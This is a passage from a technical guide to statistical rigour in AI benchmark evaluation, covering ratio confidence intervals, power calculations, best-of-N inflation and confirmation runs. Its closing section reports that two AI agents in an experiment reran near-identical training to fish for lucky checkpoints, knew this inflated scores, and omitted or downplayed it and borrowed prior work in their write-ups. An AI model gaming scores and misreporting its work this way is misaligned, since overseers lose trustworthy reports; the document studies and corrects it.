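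These intervals all treat the 1.5 points as known. If the evaluator has to estimate it from the same nine runs, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.45 (from the t-distribution with six degrees of freedom), and the interval widens to −7% to 47%. This assumes that the three methods are equally noisy. Without that assumption, the Welch approximation leaves about four degrees of freedom, and the interval widens to −11% to 51%. *A studentized permutation test for three-arm trials in the 'gold standard' design* (Mütze, Konietschke and colleagues, 2016) gives the approximation for three groups.

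### When the reference barely beats the baseline

Suppose the reference scores 62 instead of 70 and the candidate scores 60.4. R is still 20%, but the same noise is now divided by a gap of only 2 points, which gives a standard error of √1.26 / 2, or about 0.56. The approximate interval runs from −90% to 130%.

Even that interval is too narrow, because the delta method is accurate only when errors in the gap are small compared with the gap itself. Here the gap is 2 points and its standard error is 1.2, so the true gap could easily be zero, in which case R is undefined.

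Fieller's method (1940) avoids the assumption by testing every possible value of R. If the true relative score is ρ, then x − b − ρ(r − b) should be zero apart from noise, and its variance is Var(x) + (1 − ρ)² Var(b) + ρ² Var(r). The interval contains every ρ for which this expression is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. With the original 10-point gap, a ρ of 45% gives 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.06. That is 2.4 standard errors from zero, so the interval excludes 45%. A ρ of 0 gives 2 points with a standard error of 1.22, so the interval includes 0.

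| Method | 95% interval, 10-point gap | 95% interval, 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's noise only | 3% to 37% | −65% to 105% |
| Delta method | −2% to 42% | −90% to 130% |
| Fieller | −5% to 41% | Every value |

With the 2-point gap, the data cannot rule out any relative score, even 1,000%. That score predicts a gain of 20 points, which is 19.6 points above the measured 0.4, but the difference has a standard error of 11.7 points. Such a high score is possible because the true gap could be as little as a twentieth of a point, and a gain of half a point would then be ten times the gap.

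*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) explains this with a diagram. The gap is on the horizontal axis and the candidate's gain is on the vertical axis, so R is the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point. An ellipse around the point represents the uncertainty due to noise, and Fieller's interval is the range of slopes of the lines from the origin that meet the ellipse. If the ellipse touches the vertical axis, where the gap is zero, one of these lines is vertical and the range of slopes has no limit.

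Fieller's interval is therefore bounded only when the gap differs significantly from zero. With three runs per method and a known standard deviation of 1.5 points, this requires a measured gap of more than 2.4 points.

Unbounded intervals are sometimes necessary. Franz cites a proof that any method that always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. In one of his examples, a neuroscience study whose denominator was only just significantly different from zero, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method he tried put it below 10. He considers the delta method safe when the denominator's standard error is less than a third of the denominator. In the invented example, this requires a gap of at least 3.7 points, so the 10-point gap meets the condition but the 2-point gap does not.

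A tiny gap can also make a worthless candidate look moderately successful. Suppose the baseline, reference and candidate are all equally good and equally noisy. The measured R has a median of 50%, because a baseline score that is low by chance raises both the numerator and the denominator. R follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The average of R over 100 such tasks is therefore as noisy as R on a single task.

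Evaluators should calculate R from the averages instead of averaging the ratios from each seed, because some seeds will have a gap close to zero and their ratios can be enormous. In Franz's simulations, intervals based on averaged ratios became less accurate when the sample grew from 20 pairs to 500, because the bias remained while the intervals shrank.

### The bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a relative score by resampling the runs. It draws three candidate runs at random from the three that exist, allowing repeats, and does the same for the baseline and the reference. It then recalculates R from these draws. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the R values forms the interval.

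The endpoints have to vary in every draw. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), which tests ways of training language models, scores each method between a model without fine-tuning and a fine-tuned one, with three seeds for each. It correctly recomputes both endpoints in every draw, and it also resamples the test questions. But it clips each experiment's average score to between 0 and 1, so an interval can never extend outside those limits, however small the gap between the endpoints is.

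Three runs are too few for the bootstrap to work well. Resampling three values gives a standard error for their average that is √(2/3) of what it should be, or about 18% too small, and drawing more resamples does not correct this. For the invented example, I expect a nominal 95% interval to contain the true R only about 80% of the time. In Franz's simulations, coverage was slightly low for samples smaller than 15. A standard bootstrap also fails when the gap is close to zero, because it always produces finite limits. Hwang's version avoids this by resampling Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio, but it still needs more than three runs.

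Readers also need to know what the evaluator resampled. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of agents that tune machine-learning settings, resamples its tasks 20,000 times. It ran the agents that rely on commercial models only once, and warns that their intervals show sensitivity to the choice of tasks but not variation between repeated runs. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) gives a similar warning about its space-mission planning tasks, for which it calculates all 3,125 possible resamples of five cases. When it repeated one agent three times on the same five cases, the averages were 43.8, 26.9 and 34.0 out of 100, a variation that bootstrapping the cases from a single repetition does not measure.

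### How clinical trials avoid the division

Drug regulators have a close equivalent of the relative score. When a serious illness already has an effective treatment, giving patients a placebo would be unethical, so a company compares its new drug with the established one to test whether the new drug retains enough of the established drug's benefit.

The US drug regulator FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes how this worked for reteplase, a treatment for heart attacks. Earlier trials had shown that the established drug, streptokinase, reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. The agency decided that a new drug could lose at most half of this benefit. It cautiously used the lower limit, so the trial had to rule out mortality more than 1.05 points above that with streptokinase.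 The trial succeeded, and reteplase went on the market.

With placebo as the baseline and streptokinase as the reference, this tests whether R exceeds 0.5. The test relies on the old gap of at least 2.1 points still holding in the new trial. An evaluator who copies a published gap makes the same kind of assumption. In both cases, taking the lower limit of the gap, as the FDA did, is a sensible precaution.

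Some trials, including many in asthma and depression, can ethically include a placebo group and measure all three treatments together. Mielke and Munk (2009), in *The assessment and planning of non-inferiority trials for retention of effect hypotheses*, test whether the new drug retains more than a fraction Δ of the established drug's effect by checking whether this quantity is above zero:

x − Δr − (1 − Δ)b

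This is Fieller's quantity with Δ in place of ρ, and it involves no division. In the invented example with a 10-point gap, a Δ of 0.5 gives 62 − 35 − 30, or −3 points, with a standard error of 1.06. So the candidate clearly achieved less than half of the reference method's gain, although nine runs are not enough to show that it improved on the baseline at all.

Mielke and Munk also reanalyse a depression trial that shows why the reference should itself be tested against the baseline. Remission rates were 29.5% on placebo, 36.9% on the established drug paroxetine and 50.0% on the new drug duloxetine, with 84 to 88 patients in each group. R is 278%. The gap of 7.4 points between paroxetine and placebo has a standard error of 7.2, so the trial did not show that paroxetine works better than placebo. Fieller's method excludes only values of R between about −171% and 88%. The large positive values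 that remain correspond to a small benefit from paroxetine, and the large negative ones to a small harm.

Duloxetine passes the test of retaining 80% of paroxetine's effect, but that means little if paroxetine had no effect to retain. Scharpenberg and Brannath (2023), in *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design*, call such a result "both easy and worthless". The Koch-Röhmel design first requires the new drug to beat placebo, which duloxetine does by 20.5 points with a standard error of 7.3. If the reference looks weak, Scharpenberg and Brannath compare the new drug with placebo and require a gain based on the reference's historical effect.

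*Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* follows a stricter rule from Hida and Tango, which requires the reference to beat placebo by more than the loss that the trial allows.

Evaluators of AI agents can borrow the statistics, but trial groups are usually much larger than three. Even the small multiple sclerosis trials that prompted Mütze and colleagues' work had about ten patients per group. In the researchers' simulations with 30 observations in total, the test based on the t-distribution kept to its stated error rate when the data were normal. For skewed data they offer a permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly reshuffling the observations among the groups.

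### What to report

A report should give the raw difference and its interval alongside R. In the invented example, a full statement would be: "The candidate gained 2.0 points over the baseline (95% interval −1.0 to 5.0), or 20% of the reference method's gain (Fieller interval −12% to 46%), with three runs of each method." Both intervals use the multiplier of 2.45.

The test of whether the candidate beats the baseline should also use the raw difference, because the delta method can give a different answer. If the candidate had scored 62.3, the delta method's interval would run from 1% to 45%, even though the gain of 2.3 points is only 1.9 standard errors from zero. Fieller's interval always agrees with the test of the raw difference when both use the same multiplier.

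If the reference gap is not clearly above zero, evaluators should report only the raw scores, not R. However, Franz points out that reporting a ratio only when its interval is bounded can make the true confidence level much lower than the stated one. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using one set of runs to decide whether the gap is large enough and fresh runs to calculate R. They should also say how many tasks they left out.

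When several candidates are compared with the same baseline runs, any error in the baseline affects all their relative scores. Suppose ten candidates each average 62 over three runs, and all are compared with the same three baseline runs and three reference runs. Their average R of 20% has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if each candidate had its own baseline and reference runs. A baseline that happened to score one point too low would raise all ten relative scores to 27%, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experiments.

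The shared error mostly cancels in a comparison between two candidates. The difference between two of these relative scores has a standard error of 12.2 points, whereas combining their separate error bars as if the errors were independent would give 15.9. A bootstrap accounts for this cancellation if it uses the same resampled baseline and reference runs for every candidate.

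## Deciding whether a small improvement is real, and how many runs that takes

In the invented example, the candidate averages 62 and the baseline averages 60 after three runs of each, a gain of 2 points with a 95% interval of −1.0 to 5.0. The candidate may be no better than the baseline, or it may achieve half of the reference method's 10-point gain. More runs would narrow the interval, and an evaluator can calculate in advance how many are needed.

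### False alarms, misses and power

A false alarm occurs when a test indicates a difference between two equally good methods, and a miss occurs when it fails to detect a real difference. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size, so a test with 80% power misses one such difference in five. Evaluators usually accept a 5% false-alarm rate and aim for 80% power, but both numbers are conventions.

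With three runs per method and a known standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.2 points. Keeping false alarms to 5% requires a measured difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, or 2.4 points. With that threshold, the experiment would detect a true gain of 2 points only 37% of the time.

Low power also exaggerates the gains that reach significance. If the true gain is 2 points, noise has to raise the measured gain to reach the significance threshold of 2.4, and the measured gains that reach it average 3.2 points. An evaluator who publishes only significant results would therefore report an average relative score of about 32% for a method whose true score is 20%.

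The reliability of a significant result also depends on what share of the candidates truly beat the baseline. If one candidate in ten gains 2 points and the other nine match the baseline, 38% of the significant improvements are false alarms with three runs per method. With nine runs, power rises to 81% and the share of false alarms falls to 22%.

### The minimum detectable gap

The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true difference that a test detects with the chosen power. If single runs have a standard deviation s and each method has n runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s × √(2/n). The rest of the derivation takes two steps:

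1. To limit false alarms to 5%, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors.
2. A normally distributed measurement has an 80% chance of landing no more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value. The true difference must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold.

Adding the two multipliers gives:

minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/n) ≈ 2.8 × s × √(2/n)

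Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n = 2 × (2.8 × s / gap)²

Detecting a gap half as large therefore takes four times as many runs. The formula is optimistic for small n because it assumes the evaluator already knows s. An evaluator who has to estimate s from the same runs needs a t-test, which has a higher threshold. The table gives both versions for the invented example, with percentages of the 10-point reference gap.

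| Runs per method | Gap detected, s known | Gap detected, s estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 points (34%) | 4.6 points (46%) |
| 5 | 2.7 points (27%) | 3.0 points (30%) |
| 8 | 2.1 points (21%) | 2.3 points (23%) |
| 16 | 1.5 points (15%) | 1.5 points (15%) |
| 36 | 1.0 point (10%) | 1.0 point (10%) |

With this much noise, it would take about 16 runs of each method to detect a gain of 15% of the reference gap, the figure Owen and Bye report for GPT-5.6 Sol.

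The formula squares s, so an error in estimating s causes a proportionally larger error in the number of runs. A standard deviation measured from eight pilot runs is at least a quarter too low about one time in five. The evaluator would then plan nine runs or fewer when 16 are needed. Ding and Feng planned the SlowLab study from eight pilot sites, so their calculation had the same weakness.

### A lead of 0.9 points after three runs

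The top two entries on PreTrainBench, a benchmark from December 2026, average 35.6 and 34.7 over three runs. Whether this 0.9-point lead is real depends on the size of the run-to-run noise.

If both entries have the same standard deviation s, the lead of 0.9 is significant when it exceeds 1.96 × s × √(2/3), which means s must be below 0.56. If the evaluator estimates s from the same six runs, a t-test is needed and the estimate must be below 0.40. Six runs would give 80% power to detect a true lead of 0.9 only if s were below 0.39, or below 0.29 with the t-test.

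With an s of 1.5 points, as in the invented example, two equally good entries would differ by 0.9 or more 46% of the time. Detecting a true lead of 0.9 would then take 44 runs of each. *POSTTRAINBENCH* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a sister benchmark in which an agent has 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor to turn a base language model into a useful assistant. At 10 hours per run, 44 runs would take 440 processor-hours per agent, so it is often sensible to call a lead this small a tie.

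### Sharing seeds and questions

Evaluators can save runs by pairing them. They run the candidate and the baseline with the same seeds, test both on the same questions, and calculate the difference for each seed. If the two scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of a single paired difference is s × √(2(1 − ρ)), and for n pairs:

minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × s × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of zero, this formula reduces to the unpaired one. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs, so detecting a gain of 1.5 points takes eight pairs instead of 16 runs per method (or ten pairs, if the evaluator estimates the standard deviation from the pairs).

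Whether a shared seed produces any correlation depends on the methods. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compared two small neural networks in XLand-MiniGrid, a simulated grid world where an agent sees only the area in front of it and has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. One network, an LSTM, can carry information from one step to the next, and the other, an MLP, has no memory. After training with the same 30 seeds, the LSTM succeeded on 84.0% of the test maps and the MLP on 58.9%.

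The paired formula gives 3 seeds for detecting a true gap of 20 points in this setting, 11 seeds for 10 points and 43 seeds for 5 points. Three seeds are too few in practice, because a t-test needs about five.

Using the same seeds for both networks barely reduced the number of runs needed. The scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so the differences between independent runs would have a variance of about 143. The 43 seeds imply a variance of about 135 for the paired differences, and therefore a correlation of only 0.05. The networks have different architectures, which is probably why a seed that gave one a high score rarely did so for the other.

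Sharing the test maps helped much more, because some maps are hard for both networks. The MLP's average score would vary between random sets of 64 maps with a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, however many seeds the evaluator ran. Testing both networks on one fixed set removes most of this variation from the comparison, but the result then applies only to those maps. To estimate the gap to within 5 points, Reveron-Fonseca would need 21 seeds for a claim about the fixed set and 178 for a claim about new maps. Adding maps would help more than adding seeds for a claim about new maps.

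### Choosing a less noisy measure

In the same experiment, the number of seeds needed depends heavily on the measure. Reveron-Fonseca also scored each network by its average success throughout training. This measure is less noisy, so 3 seeds are enough to detect a 10-point gap, compared with 11 for final success. A third measure records only whether or not each network "acquired" the task, and detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that pass takes 93 seeds.

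The verdict is noisy because it depends only on whether two successive checks reached a threshold of at least 75%, rather than on the full learning curve. A network near that threshold can pass or fail by chance. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved networks with new random choices, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs.

A less noisy measure is not always more sensitive, however, because the gap may shrink too. The LSTM led by 25.1 points in final success but by only 5.8 points in average success during training, since both networks were poor at the start. Using the formula, I calculate that final success needs two seeds and the average needs six or seven. Sensitivity depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise, so an evaluator should compare measures on pilot data before choosing one.

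Evaluating each network three times instead of once reduces the number of seeds needed for the verdict from 93 to 46. For final success, the number needed to detect a 5-point gap only falls from 43 to 36, because most of the variation in final success comes from real differences between trained networks.

### Stopping early

An evaluator who tests for significance after every few runs and stops at the first significant result will get too many false alarms. With ten equally spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold, the overall false-alarm rate is about 19%.

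A stopping rule fixed beforehand solves this problem. For example, an evaluator could plan to check the results after nine runs of each method and again after 18, and require a difference of 2.18 standard errors at either check instead of 1.96. This is Pocock's method, which comes from clinical trials and keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. In the invented example, it has about 80% power to detect a gain of 1.5 points. If the true gain is 1.5 points, the experiment stops after nine runs nearly half the time, so it takes about 14 runs per method on average, compared with 16 for a fixed design. If the true gain is 3 points, it almost always stops after nine. If there is no gain, it usually takes all 18 runs, two more than the fixed design.

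Other tests allow the evaluator to check the results at any time. *PACE* (2026) applies one to agents that repeatedly modify themselves. It compares each new version with the current one on the same tasks, and the number of comparisons depends on how quickly evidence accumulates. A paired test with a fixed number of comparisons did equally well when the improvement was obvious. For smaller improvements, its performance depended on choosing the right number in advance, since too few comparisons miss the gain and too many waste money.

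The false-alarm limit in *PACE* applies to each decision, not to the whole series. At a limit of 5%, an agent that tries 20 useless changes has up to a 64% chance of accepting at least one, if the decisions are independent. *PACE* omits a correction for this because the one it tested was so strict that it sometimes missed the genuine improvement. Omitting it is reasonable when a later round can undo a bad change, but a published claim about the final agent still needs its own test.

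### "No difference detected" and "equivalent"

The invented candidate's gain is not significant after three runs, but this does not show that the candidate is equivalent to the baseline, because the interval of −1.0 to 5.0 points includes gains that would matter a great deal. To show equivalence, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data for the whole interval to lie within that margin.

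Showing that two methods do not differ by an important amount can take more runs than detecting an improvement. Suppose the evaluator considers a difference unimportant if it is less than 1 point, which is 10% of the reference gap. Even if the two methods are identical, it takes about 48 runs of each for an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the difference will fit between −1 and 1.

Ding and Feng set such a margin at €2 per square metre before running SlowLab, their simulated greenhouse benchmark. One question was whether agents choose better growing policies when they can read the sensors during the season instead of seeing only the totals at harvest. Sensor access lowered the average result by €0.30 to €0.76 for the four methods they tested, but none of these changes was significant. All four 95% intervals lie between −€1.88 and €0.49, so the data support the stronger conclusion that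 any effect is within the €2 margin.

The margin is generous, though, at about a quarter of the gap between the standard grower setting and the best-known policies. For each method, the interval rules out a benefit of 50 cents or more, but it does not rule out some harm.

With 48 sites, the smallest difference the study's main tests could detect with 80% power ranged from €1.30 to €3.03, depending on the comparison. In the least precise comparison, the study could easily have missed an effect of €2, so a non-significant result there would have meant little without the confidence interval.

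The opposite mistake is to treat every detectable difference as important. In the second part of the XLand-MiniGrid audit, Reveron-Fonseca tested whether the LSTM won because of its memory. A memory-free network of the same size, given the current time step as an extra input, succeeded on 91.7% of a new set of maps, compared with 95.0% for the LSTM. The 3.3-point difference was statistically significant (interval 0.9 to 6.0), but Reveron-Fonseca rejected the memory explanation because he had decided beforehand that it required a gap of at least 15 points.

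Without the time step, the memory-free network scored only 65.1%. The original 25-point lead was therefore real, but most of it came from information about how much of the episode had passed. Running more seeds would have made the lead more certain without showing where it came from.

### Published margins and the runs they need

The largest test of these ideas in AI research is *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that improve without changing the underlying model. A proposer, usually the same language model, writes new prompts, reusable instructions ("skills"), memories or tools. A selector then tests them and keeps the ones that score higher. Zeng and colleagues argue that such agents stall because the tests are too noisy to identify the good candidates, even though the proposer does write some.

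They ran seven of these methods with up to six models on four benchmarks, in 1,030 independent runs. They ran each combination at least 8 times and tested each finished agent 8 or 16 times, which let them separate testing noise from real differences between runs. The score of a method run once and tested once had a typical standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

They then collected 171 results from nine papers on such methods. The new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and the middle half of the leads fell between 1.2 and 6.6 points. Only six results averaged more than one run, and none had an error bar. The table gives the number of runs per method needed to detect each lead with 80% power. The last column shows how often the best of four methods that evolve text would score highest in a table with one run per method. Guessing would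 identify the best method 25% of the time.

| Benchmark | 1.2-point lead | 3.4-point lead | 6.6-point lead | Best method identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 33 | 5 | 2 | 67% |
| OfficeQA (questions about Treasury documents) | 75 | 10 | 3 | 51% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 152 | 19 | 6 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 181 | 23 | 6 | 33% |

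These counts use the optimistic formula, so the smallest ones are too low. Using a t-test raises the two runs for SpreadsheetBench to three, and the five to six.

The 33% for Terminal-Bench partly reflects how similar the methods are. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GEPA averaged 73.5% over all its runs and Trace2Skill averaged 72.7%. That difference is within the noise of even these averages over many runs, so it is uncertain which method is best, and choosing the wrong one would lower the score only slightly. The 33% is still a problem for papers that present a one-run table as a ranking.

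Testing each finished agent many times would make many of these comparisons practical. The number of runs needed to detect a 3.4-point lead on Terminal-Bench would fall from 23 to about three, because most of the noise there comes from testing. On ALFWorld, the number would fall only from 19 to nine.

### Choosing between candidates

The agents face the same problem each time they choose between two candidates. Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills and tested each one many times on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. They then gave several selectors the result of one attempt per skill and task, and checked whether the selectors preferred the better skill. Choosing by test score was right 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. The selection rules of two published methods, which saw two attempts, were right 48.6% of the time, and language models that read the full record of the attempt did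 no better.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this failure. If two skills succeed with probabilities p and q, and the selector tries each once and breaks ties at random, it picks the better one with probability:

½ + (p − q)/2

For skills that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, this is only 55%. A single pass or fail can hardly distinguish them, even though a 10-point improvement would be well worth having.

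A separate experiment showed that good candidates did exist. Zeng and colleagues tested 100 skills 16 times each on ten new tasks. Picking the best skill for each task gave a success rate about 3.4 points higher than luck alone would produce if all the skills were equally good.

More testing also led to better agents. Averaging 16 validation attempts per candidate instead of using one raised the final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%, on average over 16 runs of a method called SkillOpt-Lite. This is good evidence for the paper's hypothesis, since the change improved the selection without improving the proposer. Each validation also took 16 times as much computation.

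### When a large gain comes from the grading

Some papers report gains of 10 to 40 points, which even one run can detect. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on 12 benchmarks and found that many came from quirks in the grading. For example, the SpreadsheetBench grader that came with one method did not recalculate formulas, so it treated every cell with a formula as empty. An agent could raise its score by about 30 points by writing numbers instead of formulas. On a mathematics benchmark, one answer option appeared in 46 of the 106 test questions and was correct every time.

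The researchers first checked what happened when they added a single sentence to the original agent's instructions, such as one telling it to write values and not formulas. In effect, they calculated a relative score with the original agent as the baseline and the fully evolved agent as the reference. The median relative score for the single sentence was 90% across 27 combinations of model and benchmark. On SpreadsheetBench, the sentence raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 33.5% to 62.5%, while full evolution reached 64.6%, which gives a relative score of 93%.

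When they repaired the grading and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A significance test would not have exposed the problem, because the agents did score higher under the faulty grading and would have in every repeat.

On HotpotQA, a test that requires finding facts in several articles, 5 to 8 points of the gain remained after the repair because the agents had become better at finding the right articles. Two methods that rewrite the agent's own code gained 16 to 32 points on ALFWorld, where Zeng and colleagues found no grading fault. The original agent remembered only its last two steps, and one run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. A large gain is therefore a reason to look for a single cause, such as a faulty grader or a badly configured baseline.

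### Beyond prompts and tools

The formula for the number of runs applies to any comparison of averages, but the noise levels that Zeng and colleagues measured don't apply to every comparison. Their study excludes methods that retrain the model, and their evidence on choosing between candidates comes only from Terminal-Bench. In the XLand-MiniGrid experiment, where each run trains a new network, most of the noise in final success came from training. Testing each network repeatedly would therefore save few runs, although repeated testing helps a lot on Terminal-Bench.

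Zeng and colleagues also leave open whether their hypothesis holds for agents that improve a program with a repeatable score. The flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka suggests that it holds only in part. Retesting a finished program gave almost the same score, so an agent could easily tell which of two programs was better if their AUROCs differed by 0.005. Scores from separate runs of the same agent varied much more, so detecting a 0.005 difference between two agents' average scores would take about 72 runs of each.

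Scores in a search over programs are still noisy if they come from a random training process. In the RLDiscover search for better reinforcement-learning algorithms, most of the gains over the stronger starting program were within training noise. Choosing between those programs requires repeated training runs, just as choosing between prompts requires repeated attempts.

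## Removing luck, extra cost and borrowed methods from a claimed gain

Suppose the invented candidate's 62 is the highest score from eight runs. A method no better than the baseline would do just as well, because the highest of eight baseline runs averages 62.1. Extra training time or a technique that someone else had already published can also inflate a gain. Owen and Bye had to deal with all three problems in InnovationEval, the experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of a human method's gain.

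### The best of several runs

Best-of-N selection means reporting the highest of N noisy results as if it were a typical one. The highest of N independent runs is below a score x only if every run is below x. If F(x) is the probability that a single run is below x, the probability for all N is F(x)^N. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, the expected maximum is therefore:

expected maximum = mean + s × ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

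Here φ is the standard normal bell curve, Φ is the area under it to the left of x, and the integral covers all x. The table applies the formula to a method no better than the invented baseline, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a reference gap of 10.

| Runs | Expected maximum above the mean | In points | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.8 | 8% |
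| 4 | 1.03 | 1.5 | 15% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.1 | 21% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.6 | 26% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 | 38% |

Each doubling of the number of runs adds less than the one before, so a few extra attempts do much of the damage.

Repeating the whole procedure does not reveal the error. The highest score of eight runs varies less than the score of a single run, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points compared with 1.5. A second team that also reports its best of eight will probably get a similar score, which makes the false gain look reproducible.

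### Checkpoints, seeds, metrics and stopping times

The N results can also come from a single run. Training programs save checkpoints, copies of the model at different stages, and developers often report the best one. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so choosing among them inflates the score less than choosing among separate runs. If every pair of checkpoints has a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5 and no underlying trend, the best of eight checkpoints is expected to beat their average by 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 for eight separate runs.

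*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced SDPO, the human method that InnovationEval uses as its reference. The paper's main table gives the highest accuracy each method reached within one hour and within five hours of training, so a method's score can't fall as training continues. On physics questions, for example, one version of GRPO, the established method, scores 63.6% at both times. No checkpoint from the last four hours beat the best one from the first hour, and the final model may well have been worse.

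Hübotter and colleagues apply the same rule to SDPO and GRPO, so much of the inflation should cancel in the difference between them, unless one method's accuracy fluctuated more during training. They also chose each method's training settings by its five-hour accuracy. This second round of selection is fair if they tried a similar number of settings for each method.

Choosing among seeds works like choosing among runs, since each seed gives another run, and choosing among metrics has a similar effect. If an evaluator measures a useless method in three independent ways, each as noisy as the invented test, the best of the three relative scores averages 13%. Combining eight seeds with three metrics gives up to 24 results to choose from, and the best averages 29%.

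Stopping as soon as a run scores well is even more misleading. About one baseline run in eleven reaches 62, so a developer who keeps rerunning a useless method will eventually get a 62, after 11 runs on average. That successful run scores 62.7 on average, which is a relative score of 27%.

### Equal tries and confirmation runs

The simplest remedy is to count every attempt, including failed and abandoned ones, and report the average along with the best. A reader who knows that the score of 62 was the best of eight can compare it with the 62.1 expected from luck alone. But developers rarely keep a complete count, and near-identical variants are hard to count.

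Another option is to give the baseline the same number of tries. The best of eight candidate runs is then compared with the best of eight baseline runs, and two equally good methods get the same score on average. This works only if both are equally noisy. If the candidate's standard deviation were 3 points instead of 1.5, its best of eight would be 2.1 points higher than the baseline's on average, even with identical true scores. Comparing best scores also wastes data. When both methods have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two best-of-eight scores has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 0.75 for the difference between two eight-run averages.

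The most reliable remedy is a confirmation run, which the developer makes after choosing a candidate and does not use for selection. The developer first freezes the code and settings and decides how many confirmation runs to make, then runs both the candidate and the baseline that many times. Only these new runs count towards the relative score. A useless method that scored 62.1 during selection will average 60 in its confirmation runs. With nine confirmation runs of each method, the developer has about an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points.

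A confirmation run has to repeat the training as well as the test. In the earlier split of the 1.5-point standard deviation, differences between trained models had a standard deviation of 1.2 points and test noise had one of 0.9. If an evaluator trains eight models with the same method, tests each once and picks the best, its score will be about 2.1 points above the method's average. About 1.4 of those points are real quality on average, because differences between models account for 64% of the variance. Retesting the winner removes the lucky part of its test score but leaves the 1.4 points. These points are useful to someone who only wants a good model, but they don't show that the training method is better, because the next model trained that way will probably be average.

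Developers can also misuse confirmation runs by trying the runner-up after the first candidate fails and not counting it as another attempt. At the usual 5% threshold, a useless candidate shows a significant improvement 2.5% of the time, so testing three gives a 7% chance of at least one false success.

### InnovationEval's task

Owen and Bye gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and blocked their internet access. Each agent had to invent a post-training technique, meaning a way to train a language model further after its initial training, that beat a strong existing baseline. It had to do the whole project, from coming up with ideas to running experiments and writing up the result. SDPO was the reference method because it was too recent for either model to have seen.

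SDPO is designed to make better use of a model's mistakes. GRPO generates several answers to a question and gives every token of an answer the same credit, based on how the answer's score compares with the group's average. If all the answers fail, GRPO provides no training signal. In SDPO, the model recalculates the probability of each token in its answer after receiving feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution from another attempt. Training then moves the original model towards these revised probabilities, so the signal differs from token to token.

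Hübotter and colleagues report an average accuracy of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for a tuned version of GRPO on science questions and tool use. On programming problems, SDPO scores 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. If the gaps in InnovationEval were similar, a relative score of 15% would equal about half a point on the first set of tasks and one point on the second. Picking the best of many runs can easily produce differences of this size. Each of Hübotter and colleagues' training runs on the science and tool-use tasks takes about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours, so a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours would allow about 125 such runs.

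### Why Sol's 35% became 15%

Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the work within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's figure was 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

The SDPO results show how much training time can matter. On chemistry questions with Qwen3-8B, GRPO scores 65.9% after one hour of training and SDPO scores 73.2%. After five hours, GRPO reaches 74.5%. If GRPO's one-hour score is the baseline and SDPO's is the reference, plain GRPO trained for five hours gets a relative score of 118%.

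Which of two methods scores higher can depend on how much time they get, even when both get the same amount. On biology questions, SDPO leads GRPO by 15.5 points after one hour but trails it by 3.1 points after five. An evaluator should therefore fix the time limit in advance or, better, publish the scores at several times.

The scope correction dealt with luck. When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show both agents knew the repeats would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In the invented example, taking the best of four runs would give a useless method a score of 15%.

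Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and only for some metrics, while Sol did not mention them. Owen and Bye call this behaviour probable reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task intends), but say it is unclear how far it reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. The correction is the same whatever the cause, because a lucky checkpoint is not evidence that a training method works.

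Sol's small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to, so even the remaining 15% doesn't measure innovation. Both agents described their mechanisms in detail, though these did little, and barely acknowledged existing work that their reasoning showed they had used.

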